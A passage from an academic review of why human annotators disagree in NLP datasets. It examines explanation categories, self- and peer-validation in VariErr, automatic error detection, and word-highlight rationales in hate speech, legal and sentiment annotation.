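| Logical structure conflict | Logical constraints, such as claims that exclude each other | "Three is not two." |
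| Factual knowledge | Commonly known facts | "Not all houses have swimming pools." |
| Inferential knowledge | Social norms, customs and typical causes | A blue dress doesn't imply that a girl is a flower girl |

For *LITEX*, a trained annotator categorised the three explanations for each of 1,002 e-SNLI items. On 613 items (61.2%), the explanations fell into more than one category. This happened for 78% of entailment items, 57% of contradiction items and 48% of neutral items.

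These figures are much higher than LiveNLI's 13%, even though LiveNLI has at least ten explanations per item and mostly chose contested items. The main reason is probably that *LITEX* counts any difference in category. For example, one item describes a person with a pile of coconuts, and the hypothesis is that the person is near the coconuts. One worker wrote that being with the pile implies being near it, and another wrote that if the person is with the pile, they are near it. The annotator classified the first explanation as semantic and the second as inferential knowledge, although both make the same point.

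Some category boundaries depend on wording by design. *LITEX* classifies "Tall and short are not the same" as semantic but "A man cannot be both tall and short at the same time" as a logical conflict. Someone might write either sentence to express the same thought. Similarly, an annotator who writes that not all houses have swimming pools could just as well have written that the premise doesn't mention a pool.

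The annotator also split long explanations that seemed to contain several inferences, which turned 3,006 explanations into 3,108. A single worker's explanation could therefore put an item into two categories. The 102 extra pieces can account for at most 102 of the 613 items, so the explanations still varied in category on at least half of all items.

A second person categorised 201 other explanations and agreed well with the first (kappa = 0.862). This shows that trained people can apply the definitions consistently, but not that each category corresponds to a different way of thinking.

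### Comparing labels with reasons

In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the eight categories to explanations that people had written for their own labels. The explanations came from LiveNLI and VariErr. VariErr contains 500 MNLI items, for which four annotators explained each label they gave and later judged one another's reasons.

Jiang and colleagues report 1,415 explanations in LiveNLI, while Hong and colleagues report 1,404. The LiveNLI paper also says that its 48 annotators labelled an average of 29.3 items each, or about 1,406 in total, which is closer to the lower count. The two reported counts differ by less than 1%, and the difference affects none of the findings.

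The other discrepancy is that Hong and colleagues call VariErr's 1,933 explanations "model-generated". If that were true, their results would describe a language model's reasons rather than people's. But *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) states that the annotators explained each label themselves, and *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes the dataset the same way. Hong and colleagues also write a few lines later that the same people supplied the labels and the explanations, so "model-generated" is almost certainly a slip.

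To compare labels with reasons, they grouped items by how the labels of four annotators had split. For LiveNLI they chose the four people with the most items in common, 115 in all. They then calculated the share of pairs of explanations that fell into the same category, and a score for how similar the explanations were in meaning:

| Split of the four labels | Same category, VariErr | Same category, LiveNLI | Text similarity, VariErr | Text similarity, LiveNLI |
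|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 0.76 | 0.62 | 52.9 | 58.1 |
| Three against one | 0.60 | 0.56 | 52.8 | 54.5 |
| Two against two | 0.56 | 0.60 | 49.2 | 55.3 |
| Three different labels | 0.50 | 0.54 | 48.2 | 53.6 |

Even when the four annotators used all three labels, about half of the pairs of explanations shared a category, well above chance. In VariErr, for example, two annotators who assigned their usual categories at random would match about a quarter of the time. When all four agreed on the label, 24% of the pairs in VariErr and 38% in LiveNLI still had different categories. In LiveNLI, then, how the labels split barely predicts whether the reasons are of the same kind.

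The differences in text similarity are small, less than five points between the highest and lowest groups in each dataset. Hong and colleagues nevertheless conclude that shared categories reflect the similarity of explanations better than shared labels do. In VariErr, the groups rank in the same order on label agreement, category agreement and text similarity, so that dataset can't support the conclusion. The conclusion depends on LiveNLI, where evenly split items have higher category agreement and text similarity than items split three to one. That difference in similarity is 0.9 points, between groups of 27 and 40 items. Hong and colleagues call the result tentative in the body of the paper, which is fairer than the firmer wording in their abstract.

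### The same reason for different labels

In one premise, which appears in both datasets, an author begins with a set of hunches about what can go wrong in agency management and what evidence would support or contradict them. The hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. One LiveNLI annotator chose neutral because the premise gives no information about whether they were plausible. Another chose contradiction and explained, "It wasn't stated that the hunches were not realistic." Both explanations count as absence of mention because both annotators pointed to something the premise doesn't state.

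Hong and colleagues use this example to show that people can give the same reason and still choose different labels. The two annotators agree about what the premise leaves out, but one seems to treat an unstated claim as undecided and the other as false. LiveNLI's instructions offered "can be either true or false" as an answer, which fits an unstated claim better, so the second annotator may have made a mistake that can't be seen from the shared category alone.

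Two other annotators also chose contradiction, and Hong and colleagues classified both of their explanations as inferential knowledge. One argued that someone planning to write about a topic probably knows enough to have realistic ideas about it. The other wrote that the author "gave evidence to support his hunches". In the premise, the author only has ideas about what would count as evidence, so this explanation looks like a misreading. The eight categories sort explanations by the kind of reason given, regardless of its quality.

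### Which comes first, the reason or the label?

Hong and colleagues also calculated two versions of Cohen's kappa for each pair of annotators. The first, $\kappa(T \mid L)$, measures how well the annotators' explanation categories match on items where they chose the same label. The second, $\kappa(L \mid T)$, measures how well their labels match on items where their explanations fell into the same category. The second was higher in both datasets. Annotators usually chose the same label when they gave the same kind of reason, but they often gave different kinds of reasons for the same label.

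They explain this by proposing that annotators first reason about the sentences and then choose a label, and that most of the variation arises during the reasoning.

However, the same pattern would appear if annotators chose the label first. Suppose there are three equally common labels and six categories, with two categories suited to each label. Two annotators choose their labels without considering any reasons. Each then tosses a coin to decide which of the two suitable categories to use. If they end up with the same category, they must have chosen the same label, so $\kappa(L \mid T)$ is 1. If they chose the same label, their categories match half the time. Chance agreement across six equally common categories is 1/6, which gives

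$$\kappa(T \mid L) = \frac{1/2 - 1/6}{1 - 1/6} = 0.4.$$

These imaginary annotators never use a reason to choose a label, yet they show the asymmetry very strongly because the categories are finer than the labels and each category fits only one label.

Some of the real categories nearly determine the label. In every dataset that Hong and colleagues examined, most explanations in the "absence of mention" category accompany a neutral label, so two annotators who both use this category will usually agree on the label. The two knowledge categories, however, occur with all three labels. At least part of the asymmetry therefore comes from the scheme itself. The person who categorised the e-SNLI explanations for *LITEX* could also see the label, and if the same was true in Hong and colleagues' study, the label may have influenced which categories some explanations were given.

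A simple check would be to shuffle each annotator's explanations among the items that annotator gave the same label, and recalculate both kappas. Shuffling would keep the link between categories and labels but remove any connection to particular items, so any remaining asymmetry could not be evidence about how people reasoned on those items.

### Individual habits

The annotators also differed in the kinds of reasons they usually gave. One LiveNLI annotator relied on inferential knowledge in 54% of explanations, while the other three did so in 16% to 26%. In VariErr, one annotator cited absence of mention in 44% of explanations and another in 28%, even though the second chose neutral more often.

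Some of these differences seem to reflect real differences in reasoning. One premise gives a man's phone number with the area code 202, and the hypothesis gives the same number with the area code 555. Most annotators wrote only that the numbers don't match. The annotator who favoured inferential knowledge considered that the man might have several numbers, but judged this unlikely for a business contact.

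Other differences come from phrasing. When a premise had the word "magnified" and the hypothesis had "amplified" in its place, one annotator wrote that the words mean the same thing, which counts as semantic. Another wrote that magnification is a form of amplification, which counts as inferential knowledge.

Hong and colleagues suggest that such habits can lead people to different labels. This is plausible, because someone who readily fills gaps with background knowledge has less reason to answer neutral, and the annotator with 54% chose neutral least often of the four. But someone who dislikes the neutral label would also have fewer occasions to write that something isn't mentioned. Four annotators per dataset are too few to establish which explanation is right or how common either habit is.

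Each explanation also received only one category, based on its most prominent reason. The annotator who doubted that "most pundits" meant a large following added that the pundits might follow Stephanopoulos for other reasons, and one category can't cover both doubts. Hong and colleagues propose allowing several categories per explanation in future work.

All of these explanations are in English, and Jiang and colleagues expect other languages to add new sources of disagreement. Russian, for example, has no articles, so a Russian hypothesis about the sunken boat would not distinguish "a boat" from "the boat", and annotators would have one less clue about whether the premise and hypothesis describe the same event.

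## Repeated judgements that separate mistakes from valid disagreement

The six misreadings in LiveNLI are only those that an outsider could spot. The person who wrote an explanation may notice more if asked to review it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues designed VariErr around having annotators review their own explanations.

### Two rounds of annotation

Four annotators, Weber-Genzel and three Master's students in computational linguistics, first labelled 500 MNLI items from the set that Nie and colleagues had relabelled. They could choose several labels for an item and justified each label in one sentence, which produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs. They also answered "I don't know" 331 times, and those answers were not used in the second round.

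The second round began at least a month after the first ended. For each item, the four annotators saw all the label-explanation pairs they had written, including their own, without names. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, answering "yes", "no" or "I don't know". Each annotator judged all 1,933 pairs, which gave 7,732 judgements. They worked separately and could accept any number of labels for an item, whereas in ordinary adjudication annotators discuss an item until they agree on one label.

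An explanation is self-validated if its author answers "yes" about it; "I don't know" does not count. It is peer-validated if at least two of the other three annotators answer "yes". A label is an error if none of the explanations given for it on that item is self-validated.

This rule applies to labels, so it can miss an individual's mistake. In one item, the premise is that an avenue extends less than three blocks to the sea, and the hypothesis is "The sea isn't even three blocks away." All four annotators wrote an explanation for entailment. One later rejected all four explanations, including her own, but the other three stood by theirs. Entailment therefore remains a valid label, and her change of mind does not add to the error count.

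### The price of newspaper preprints

Another premise states that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece". The hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as five dollars. The annotators used all three labels:

| Label | Explanation, in short | Author's later answer | "Yes" from the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Five dollars for a piece of newspaper | No | 0 |
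| Neutral | The premise mentions only how low the price may be | Yes | 3 |
| Neutral | The premise doesn't give the maximum price | Yes | 3 |
| Contradiction | The premise gives 5 or 6 cents, not five dollars | No | 2 |

Self-validation keeps only neutral, which makes entailment and contradiction errors. Peer validation keeps neutral and contradiction.

The author's verdict on this item seems better. A price that might be as low as five cents could also be much higher, so the premise doesn't rule out five dollars. The two peers who accepted the contradiction may have read the premise as stating the usual price, or been generous about what "makes sense". One of them had chosen neutral herself and accepted both labels in the second round.

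### What the annotators withdrew

Across the dataset, peers were stricter than authors:

| | Before validation | Self-validated | Peer-validated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 1,933 | 1,712 | 1,601 |
| Distinct labels, counted once per item | 878 | 749 | 642 |
| Labels per item | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Agreement (alpha with MASI distance) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

When the annotators judged their own labels again, they took back 129 of the 878 (15%), which were counted as errors. They took back a quarter of the contradiction labels and a fifth of the entailment labels, but only 6% of the neutral ones.

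Weber-Genzel and colleagues conclude from the rise in agreement that label variation often conceals errors. But the procedure itself produces some of that rise. Peer validation keeps an explanation only if at least two other annotators accept it, so the remaining labels necessarily show more agreement. Self-validation does not depend on other annotators' acceptance, so its rise from 0.35 to 0.50 is better evidence. After the annotators had withdrawn everything they no longer endorsed, an average of one and a half labels per item still remained, so mistakes they could recognise account for only part of the disagreement.

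The paper also reports, confusingly, that annotators identified errors in 188 of the 500 items. This is impossible under the rule above, because 129 erroneous labels cannot be spread over more than 129 items. Annotators did not endorse 221 of their own explanations, so 188 must be the number of items with at least one such explanation. The item about the avenue by the sea is one of these, although its withdrawn explanations for entailment do not make that label an error.

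The rule also disadvantages readings that only one annotator has. Suppose annotators fail to endorse 11.4% of their own explanations, the overall rate in VariErr, and do so at random, regardless of the explanations' quality. A label with one explanation then has an 11.4% chance of being counted as an error. For a label with two explanations from different annotators, the chance is 1.3%, because both annotators would have to fail to endorse their own. An unusual but sound reading is therefore much more likely to be counted as an error than a common one, even if the annotator who gave it is just as sure of it.

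Self-validation misses some mistakes because the annotator makes them again in the second round. The LiveNLI annotator who believed that all metaphors are similes would presumably endorse that explanation a month later. An annotator may also reject a badly worded explanation that she wrote for a good label, since annotators judge the explanation in the second round. Self-validation therefore tests whether people stand by their stated reasons, which is close to testing whether those reasons are valid, but not the same.

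### Correction or change of mind

An annotator may withdraw a label because she notices a slip or because someone else's argument has persuaded her. Both are possible in VariErr, where annotators read each other's explanations before judging their own.

Both seem to have happened on one item. The premise is that students of human misery "can savor its underlying sadness and futility", and the hypothesis is that they will be delighted to see how sad it is. One annotator chose contradiction because she took "savor" to mean understanding rather than enjoying. She later rejected that explanation and accepted two explanations for neutral, so she seems to have corrected a mistake about a word. Another annotator chose neutral because it isn't clear whether the students will be delighted. In the second round she rejected this reason and accepted a colleague's argument that "can savor" implies "will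 be delighted". Her first reason was a good one, and two of the other annotators accepted it, but the two withdrawals look the same in the data.

The design reduces social pressure because annotators didn't know whose explanations they were judging and didn't have to reach a consensus. However, an explanation can be just as persuasive without its author's name.

People often change their answers without hearing any arguments. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowd workers label the same 200 texts twice, two weeks apart, without seeing anyone else's reasons. The researchers took 50 texts from each of four tasks, choosing ones on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Workers repeated their own label 74.2% of the time overall, 72.6% in natural language inference and 74.4% for offensive language. The most consistent worker repeated 81.5% of their labels.

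VariErr's annotators could therefore have failed to endorse 11% of their own explanations even without persuasion. But if people change more than a quarter of their answers on contested items for no apparent reason, a changed answer isn't necessarily a correction. The two rates are not directly comparable, since VariErr's annotators had more training and were judging a written reason instead of choosing a label again. Still, some withdrawn labels probably reflect only a different mood or a stricter standard that day.

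The peers' judgements suggest that this is most likely for neutral. Authors did not endorse 61 of their own explanations for that label, but at least two peers accepted 35 of those. For entailment and contradiction, the peers mostly agreed with the author's rejection. Many of the rejected neutral explanations therefore look like defensible reasons that their authors no longer found convincing. Researchers could measure the effect of other people's arguments by having authors judge their own explanations both before and after seeing those of others.

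### Repeating the label without the reason

Abercrombie and colleagues had hoped to learn why people disagree from repeated labels alone. If annotators disagree with each other but each repeats her own answer, the item should be subjective, with people holding different but stable views. If they also change their own answers, the cause should be an ambiguous or difficult item, or poor annotation.

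To test this, two postdoctoral researchers read the items and classified each as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Agreement differed only slightly between the three groups, and the differences were not statistically significant. The test was weak because the two researchers' agreement on the classification was also low, with a kappa of 0.47 for NLI, 0.26 for offensive language and 0.02 for deciding whether an expression refers to something. Abercrombie and colleagues accept that the experiment failed to validate their scheme.

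A second explanation might have shown whether an annotator who switched from entailment to neutral had read the sentence differently or had only become stricter about what counts as entailment.

Researchers can also look for stable views by comparing groups of annotators. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a statistical model that estimates how competent each annotator is and whether groups consistently choose different labels. If they do, the model infers a separate correct label for each group instead of treating the smaller group's labels as mistakes. This requires neither explanations nor a second round. But the reader who thought that a museum's wax models must attract thousands of visitors may not belong to a group that shares her view, and labels alone would give little reason to distinguish hers from noise.

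### Finding errors automatically

A second round of judgements adds many hours of work. VariErr's annotators each spent about 26 hours on the first round and another 15 on the second. Researchers have long tried to avoid this extra work through annotation error detection, in which a program ranks labels by how suspicious they look so that people can recheck the most suspicious ones.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested several methods of ranking the 878 labels by how likely they were to be errors. The annotators who had assigned the labels judged 129 of them to be errors. Each ranking was scored by average precision, which is the percentage of errors among the labels from the top of the list down to each true error, averaged over all the true errors. A perfect ranking scores 100 and a random one about 14.7, since 14.7% of the labels are errors.

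| Basis of the ranking | Used explanations? | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | No | 14.7 |
| GPT-3.5's ratings | Yes | 17.6 |
| Metadata Archaeology (training dynamics) | No | 17.7 |
| Datamaps (training dynamics) | No | 22.8 |
| GPT-4's ratings | Yes | 31.3 |
| Votes of 100 crowd workers | No | 32.5 |
| Votes of the four annotators | No | 40.8 |
| Peers' approvals, averaged per explanation | Yes | 42.2 |
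| Peers' approvals, added up | Yes | 46.5 |

Methods based on training dynamics train a small classifier on the labels and record how its predictions change during training. Datamaps, for example, treats a label as suspicious if the classifier gave it a low probability on average. These methods have trouble with contested items because a valid minority label can be as hard to learn as a wrong one.

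The comparison is now mainly of historical interest, since its language models are several generations old. It was also uneven, because GPT-4 and the peers had read the explanations, while the methods based on training dynamics had only the sentences and labels. Weber-Genzel and colleagues suggest that this may be why GPT-4 did better, but they did not test this by running GPT-4 without the explanations.

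Counting how many of the four annotators chose a label worked nearly as well as the peers' average approval. The error rule favours this method, because a label chosen by more annotators has more chances of being endorsed. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by these votes and used Datamaps to break ties, average precision reached 50.4, higher than the peers' best score. This was the most successful method of finding errors, and it used no explanations, even though explanations were essential for defining the errors.

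Later work uses language models for more of this checking. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used them in place of human annotators in both of VariErr's rounds, while *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) describes a system that uses them to point human reviewers to the items most likely to be wrong. FOLIO and MALLS are datasets for translating English sentences into formal logic. People checked 275 items from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS, and found errors in about 42% of each set. When the researchers scored leading language models against the corrected answers, accuracy rose by 11 to 23 percentage points, because many of the models' apparent errors had been errors in the answer key.

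### Measuring the sources of disagreement

VariErr's judgements can also help estimate how much of the disagreement comes from the items and how much from the annotators. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew et al.) adapts a model from psychological testing and survey research that treats every recorded answer as a true value plus error.

They distinguish four sources of variation. Some items are hard for everyone. Some annotators have lasting tendencies, such as missing sarcasm. Situations vary too, and a tired annotator may give an answer that she would not normally give. Finally, annotators may have different but stable ideas of the right answer to a particular item. Chew and colleagues write this last source as

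$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij},$$

where $\mu_j$ is the shared interpretation of item $j$, $\delta_{ij}$ is annotator $i$'s personal departure from it, and $\mu_{ij}$ is the answer that is correct by her own lights. The addition is schematic, since labels are not numbers.

They then define error in two ways. If all annotators share one truth, the correct label is the one whose explanations received the most approvals in VariErr's second round, and a vote for any other label is an error. If each annotator has her own truth, a vote is an error only if she later rejected her own explanation for it.

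The item about human misery shows how much the two definitions differ. Neutral received four approvals and entailment two, so the shared truth is neutral. By the first definition, the annotator who chose entailment and stood by it made an error, and the one who chose neutral and then changed her mind did not. The second definition reverses both results.

With a shared truth, the odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on unambiguous ones. In this model, an otherwise average item has an error probability of about 6% if it is unambiguous and about 35% if it is ambiguous. Sentence length, shared words and shared names made no detectable difference.

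This result is less informative than it sounds, because "ambiguous" here means that annotators accepted explanations for more than one label. If only one label can be correct and people accept two, votes for the other label are errors by definition. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that they derived ambiguity from the annotations, and they present it as describing where errors cluster, not what causes them.

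With individual truths, the direction reversed, and annotators had lower odds of rejecting their own explanations on ambiguous items (odds ratio 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.92). Chew and colleagues take this to mean that annotators found their own decisions on ambiguous items coherent even when others disagreed. They may be right, but the definition of ambiguity again contributes to the result. If the only supporter of a second label withdraws it, and nobody else accepts it, the item no longer counts as ambiguous. Withdrawals therefore tend to move items into the unambiguous group, which would push the odds ratio below 1 even if ambiguity had no effect on annotators' confidence.

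The estimate for situational variation has a more basic problem. Measuring this variation would require the same person to do the same task on different occasions, but the model's two "trials" are two ways of coding one annotation. The first uses only the label, and the second also uses whether the annotator later accepted her explanation. Differences between these codings are therefore not evidence about tiredness or distraction. The second coding also produces some strange results, such as counting the entailment vote on the newspaper item as correct because the label differs from the shared truth and the annotator rejected her explanation.

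### One truth or several

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the VariErr task better than a shared one. They proposed a test to help decide between the two, using all the second-round judgements, including those of other people's explanations. It estimates how much the chance of approval varies with the item, the annotator who wrote the explanation (the labeller), the judge, and the particular combination of labeller and judge. If there is a shared truth, the item should matter far more than anything else. If there are individual truths, the labeller and the combination should matter far more than the item, because people would regularly accept explanations from people who think like them and reject the rest.

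The estimated variances were:

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 |
| Item | 0.94 |
| Combination of labeller and judge | 0.23 |
| Labeller | 0.02 |

These numbers don't meet the stated condition for individual truths, because the variance between items is four times that between combinations and nearly fifty times that between labellers. They don't meet the condition for a shared truth either, because the largest source of variance is the judge. Some annotators approved explanations much more readily than others. But a strict judge and a lenient one may agree about the right label and differ only in how good an explanation has to be before it "makes sense".

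Strictness probably also explains why, in Chew and colleagues' model of individual truths, annotators differed greatly in how often they rejected their own explanations (a variance of 1.41) while items hardly differed. In that model, the labeller and the judge are always the same person, so an annotator who makes many mistakes looks the same as one who judges herself harshly. The test with all the judgements can separate the two, and it shows that who wrote the explanation made almost no difference.

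The variance of 0.23 for combinations is the most direct sign that some annotators share an interpretation, but it is hard to interpret. In four of the sixteen combinations, annotators are judging their own explanations. If people judge their own explanations more favourably than other people's, those four will differ from the rest even if no two annotators think alike. Refitting the model without them would show how much of the variance remains. Chew and colleagues also point out that two annotators may agree regularly because they share a bad habit, such as relying too much on words that the sentences have in common.

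With only four annotators, all of these estimates except the one for items are uncertain. Each annotator's strictness is estimated from nearly two thousand judgements, but there are only four people from whom to estimate the variance between annotators, and one unusually harsh annotator could account for much of it.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, used another method to look for lasting differences between the same four annotators. They trained classifiers to identify who had written a label and explanation, a task on which guessing would be right 25% of the time. Classifiers using numerical representations of the meaning of the whole annotation, including the premise and hypothesis, were only 41.9% accurate, because explanations of the same item resemble each other whoever writes them. Removing much of the item's content from these representations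 raised accuracy to about 57%. Accuracy reached 96.4% when they averaged the representations of 50 annotations by the same person.

They also shuffled the annotators' names among the four explanations of each item, which leaves the content unchanged but breaks its link to a particular person. Writing style differed much more between annotators in the real data than in the shuffled data, so the annotators do have stable habits. Some of these habits concern the choice of label, as one annotator used neutral most often and another contradiction. Others concern the writing itself. One annotator wrote longer explanations, and another used more words like "might" and more first-person pronouns. A classifier can identify people by such habits even if they agree about what the sentences mean, so its success is weak evidence that each annotator has her own truth.

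## Highlighted reasons in hate speech, legal and search judgements

In NLI, annotators mostly disagreed about what two short sentences mean or imply. In other tasks, annotators can understand a text the same way and still disagree about which insults are tolerable, which facts matter in law or how much of an answer a web page has to contain. Researchers studying these tasks have often collected rationales, which are highlighted words in the text, instead of written explanations. Highlights are easy to compare between annotators, but they don't show what an annotator thought about the words.

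### Whose label the highlights justify

For HateXplain, Mathew and colleagues searched the social networks Twitter and Gab for posts containing words from lists of abusive terms. They tried out 621 crowd workers on 20 posts each and kept 253. Three workers then labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and named any community it targeted. If most of them had chosen hate speech or offensive, two or three workers highlighted the words that justified the label. They marked about 5.5 words per post on average.

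A set of highlights may not give the reason for the vote recorded beside it. Mathew and colleagues describe the task in one passage as justifying the worker's own classification, and in another as justifying the "final class", which is the majority label. They also mention that they could not always get the original annotator to do the highlighting. The highlights recorded beside a dissenting vote may therefore support the label the dissenter rejected, or may come from someone else.

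For many disagreements, the dataset has highlights from at most one side. When the majority labelled a post normal, nobody highlighted anything, so a lone worker who thought it hateful didn't have to mark the hateful part. A lone worker who voted normal had no words to mark.

The highlights often fall on the same few words. The three most common content words in the hate speech rationales, two of them slurs, occur in 30% of the hate speech posts. The equivalent figure for offensive posts is 47%. Because the researchers found the posts by searching for abusive terms, these figures are weak evidence of how often abuse depends on single words elsewhere.

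*HateBRXplain* (Salles, Vargas and Benevenuto, 2025) adds rationales to *HateBR* (2021), a corpus of 7,000 comments from the Instagram accounts of Brazilian politicians that specialists had annotated. Working from the existing labels, two graduate students highlighted the shortest stretches of text that conveyed the offence in each of the 3,500 offensive comments. The other 3,500 comments have no highlights.

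One student marked 7.7 words per comment and the other 5.1, in comments that average about 15 words. Salles and colleagues infer that the first needed more context to recognise an offence, though she may have been less strict about what counts as the shortest stretch. The students' highlights overlapped by 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, but random highlights of the same lengths overlapped by 0.49. Calculated the way kappa is, the students' agreement was only about 37% of what was possible beyond chance.

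### Overlap in one post

The usual way to compare two rationales is token overlap, also called intersection over union. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of words that two annotators highlighted, their overlap is

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the number of words both marked divided by the number that at least one of them marked.

*Disagreeing Rationales* gives the highlights for a HateXplain post that attacks supporters of illegal immigration and Islamic refugees as "idiot liberal progressives" and globalists:

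| Annotator | Label | Highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hate speech | illegal, immigration, islamic, liberal, progressives, globalists |
| 2 | Offensive | immigration, islamic, culture, refugees, idiot, liberal, progressives, globalists |
| 3 | Hate speech | illegal, immigration, islamic, progressives, globalists |

Annotators 1 and 3, who both chose hate speech, marked six different words between them and had five in common, an overlap of 0.83. Annotator 2 shares five of nine words with annotator 1 (0.56) and four of nine with annotator 3 (0.44).

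Annotator 2 marked eight of the post's nine content words, all of which are in the table, and left out only "illegal". Someone who marks nearly every word is likely to be the only one to mark some of them, so the fact that only she marked "idiot" is weak evidence that she objected to the insult while the others objected to an attack on social groups. She was also the only one to mark "culture" and "refugees", which fit an attack on a group better than a personal insult. The length of her rationale also lowers her scores, because a set of eight words and a set of five can overlap by at most 5/8, or 0.63.

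The match between the other two annotators is a little more informative. If they had picked six and five of the nine content words at random, the chance of the smaller set falling entirely within the larger one would be only 1 in 21, so they probably had similar ideas about which words mattered. But one post chosen as an illustration can't show that people who agree on a label usually highlight the same words.

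The highlights make it unlikely that annotator 2 disagreed because she overlooked what the others had seen. Assuming the highlights are hers, she marked all but one of the words they marked and still chose a different label. To find out whether "idiot" affected the choice, researchers could remove it and ask new annotators to label the post.

The average overlap between annotators across HateXplain is only 0.35, so this post is far from typical. *Disagreeing Rationales* gives an average of 0.67 for the Portuguese comments. Salles and colleagues report the same figure, but they counted two stretches of text as a full match if they overlapped by at least half. If *Disagreeing Rationales* took its figure from them, the English and Portuguese averages are not on the same scale.

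Krippendorff's alpha for the highlights is 0.49 in HateXplain and 0.62 in HateBRXplain, compared with 0.42 and 0.75 for the labels. The alphas for labels measure agreement on whole posts, while those for highlights measure agreement on words, and no one highlighted the posts that most annotators considered normal. The higher alpha for highlights in HateXplain therefore doesn't mean that its annotators agreed more about reasons than about labels, or that people who disagreed about a label had the same reason.

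### What happens when highlights are merged

Developers who train classifiers on rationales usually merge them first, as they merge votes. A majority rationale keeps the words that more than half of the annotators marked. For the immigration post, it is identical to annotator 1's rationale and leaves out "idiot", "culture" and "refugees". A union rationale keeps every word that anyone marked, all nine in this case. A soft rationale weights each word by the share of annotators who marked it, so "immigration" gets 1, "illegal" gets 2/3 and "idiot" gets 1/3.

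*Disagreeing Rationales* compares classifiers trained on each kind. The table shows results for Eilertsen and colleagues' attention-training method. "Distance from votes" is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities and the annotators' vote shares, which is 0 if they are equal. "Match" is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the words with high attention match the human highlights.

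| Dataset | Rationales | Labels | Accuracy | Distance from votes | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Majority | Majority | 0.696 | 0.180 | 0.651 |
| HateXplain | Union | Majority | 0.674 | 0.124 | 0.612 |
| HateXplain | Random words | Majority | 0.659 | 0.131 | 0.635 |
| HateXplain | Soft | Soft | 0.684 | 0.120 | 0.681 |
| HateBRXplain | Majority | Majority | 0.904 | 0.061 | 0.745 |
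| HateBRXplain | Union | Majority | 0.897 | 0.063 | 0.556 |
| HateBRXplain | Random words | Majority | 0.904 | 0.061 | 0.535 |
| HateBRXplain | Soft | Soft | 0.909 | 0.048 | 0.655 |

On HateXplain, the model trained on soft labels and rationales came much closer to the annotators' votes, with slightly lower accuracy. This may be because the soft labels are the votes themselves. The union version is a better test of what the rationales contribute, because it uses majority labels, and it came almost as close. But randomly sampled words worked nearly as well, so the model may not have learned anything about the dissenters' votes from their words. Perhaps any departure from the majority rationale makes the model less certain, which would bring it closer to divided votes.

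The results are mixed, although the researchers conclude that softer representations generally do better. On the Portuguese comments, the model trained on majority rationales matched the human highlights best. In a second training method, the model learns to predict hidden parts of the rationales before it learns to classify. With this method, the majority version came closest to the votes in both datasets. The researchers trained every model with the same random seed, so small differences may be due to chance.

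A model can highlight the same words as a dissenting annotator without predicting how the annotators' labels were split. For the immigration post, one of the soft models highlighted all nine words, each of which at least one annotator had also highlighted. But it gave "offensive" a probability of 0.7, though only one of the three annotators had chosen that label.

In a small study for the same paper, five people rated the soft model's highlights for 40 HateXplain posts. Their ratings were close for a post that used a slur for Muslims and the phrase "worthless dog". They differed widely on a post joking that girls in the Boy Scouts could bring the boys sandwiches "like real women". The model highlighted "real" and "women", among other words, and ratings of how much sense these highlights made ranged from 1 to 4 out of 5. The contempt in that post comes from a stereotype that readers have to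 supply, so no choice of highlighted words would fully explain the label. The raters also scored how well the highlights reflected what had influenced the model, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't tell this by reading the highlights.

### Groups that agree on the label

People who agree on a label may still highlight different words, and some of those differences may be linked to social group. Jakobsen and colleagues tested this with 744 annotators in six equal groups, defined by age (under 36 or over 37) and ethnicity (Black, Latino or white). The annotators labelled the sentiment of reviews or answered common-sense questions, rather than judging hate speech. Each completed about ten items and highlighted the words that supported their answers.

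One annotator from each of six groups labelled each item. Jakobsen and colleagues compared highlights only on the 522 of 1,243 items that all six annotators had given the same label. White annotators' highlights were on average the most similar to other people's. Young Black annotators' highlights were the least similar, especially in the two sentiment datasets.

This is limited evidence of group differences, because no two people from the same group highlighted the same item, so the study couldn't measure how much members of a group differ from one another. The low similarity for young Black annotators could come from a way of marking evidence that they share and other groups don't, or they could differ just as much among themselves. Assigning at least two annotators from each group to every item would distinguish these possibilities.

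It is also unclear whether people who highlight different words are reasoning differently. In one example, the question is where you would find people standing in a line outside, and the agreed answer is a bus depot. Jakobsen and colleagues suggest that one person might choose it because of "people standing" and another because of "a line outside", but both could have pictured the same queue.

They then computed attributions for 16 language models and compared the highest-scoring words with each group's highlights. In the sentiment datasets, the models usually matched older annotators better than younger ones of the same ethnicity, but for film reviews they matched younger white annotators better than older ones. The groups differed little on the common-sense questions. With one of the two attribution methods, the average match was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best- and worst-matched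 groups were about 0.05 apart.

A model that predicted a group's labels well did not necessarily match that group's highlights. Larger models were generally better at predicting labels, but in most comparisons they matched people's highlights less well. Equal accuracy across groups therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's attributions will seem equally plausible to each group. These differences in plausibility don't show that the models reason like older people.

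### Two human rights lawyers

In *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2023), two human rights lawyers read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Both were co-authors of the paper. One had worked at the court and the other was a visiting professor of law. For each article of the European Convention on Human Rights that the applicant said the state had violated, the lawyers predicted the outcome and highlighted the facts that made a violation more or less likely. This gave 76 pairs of a case and an article.

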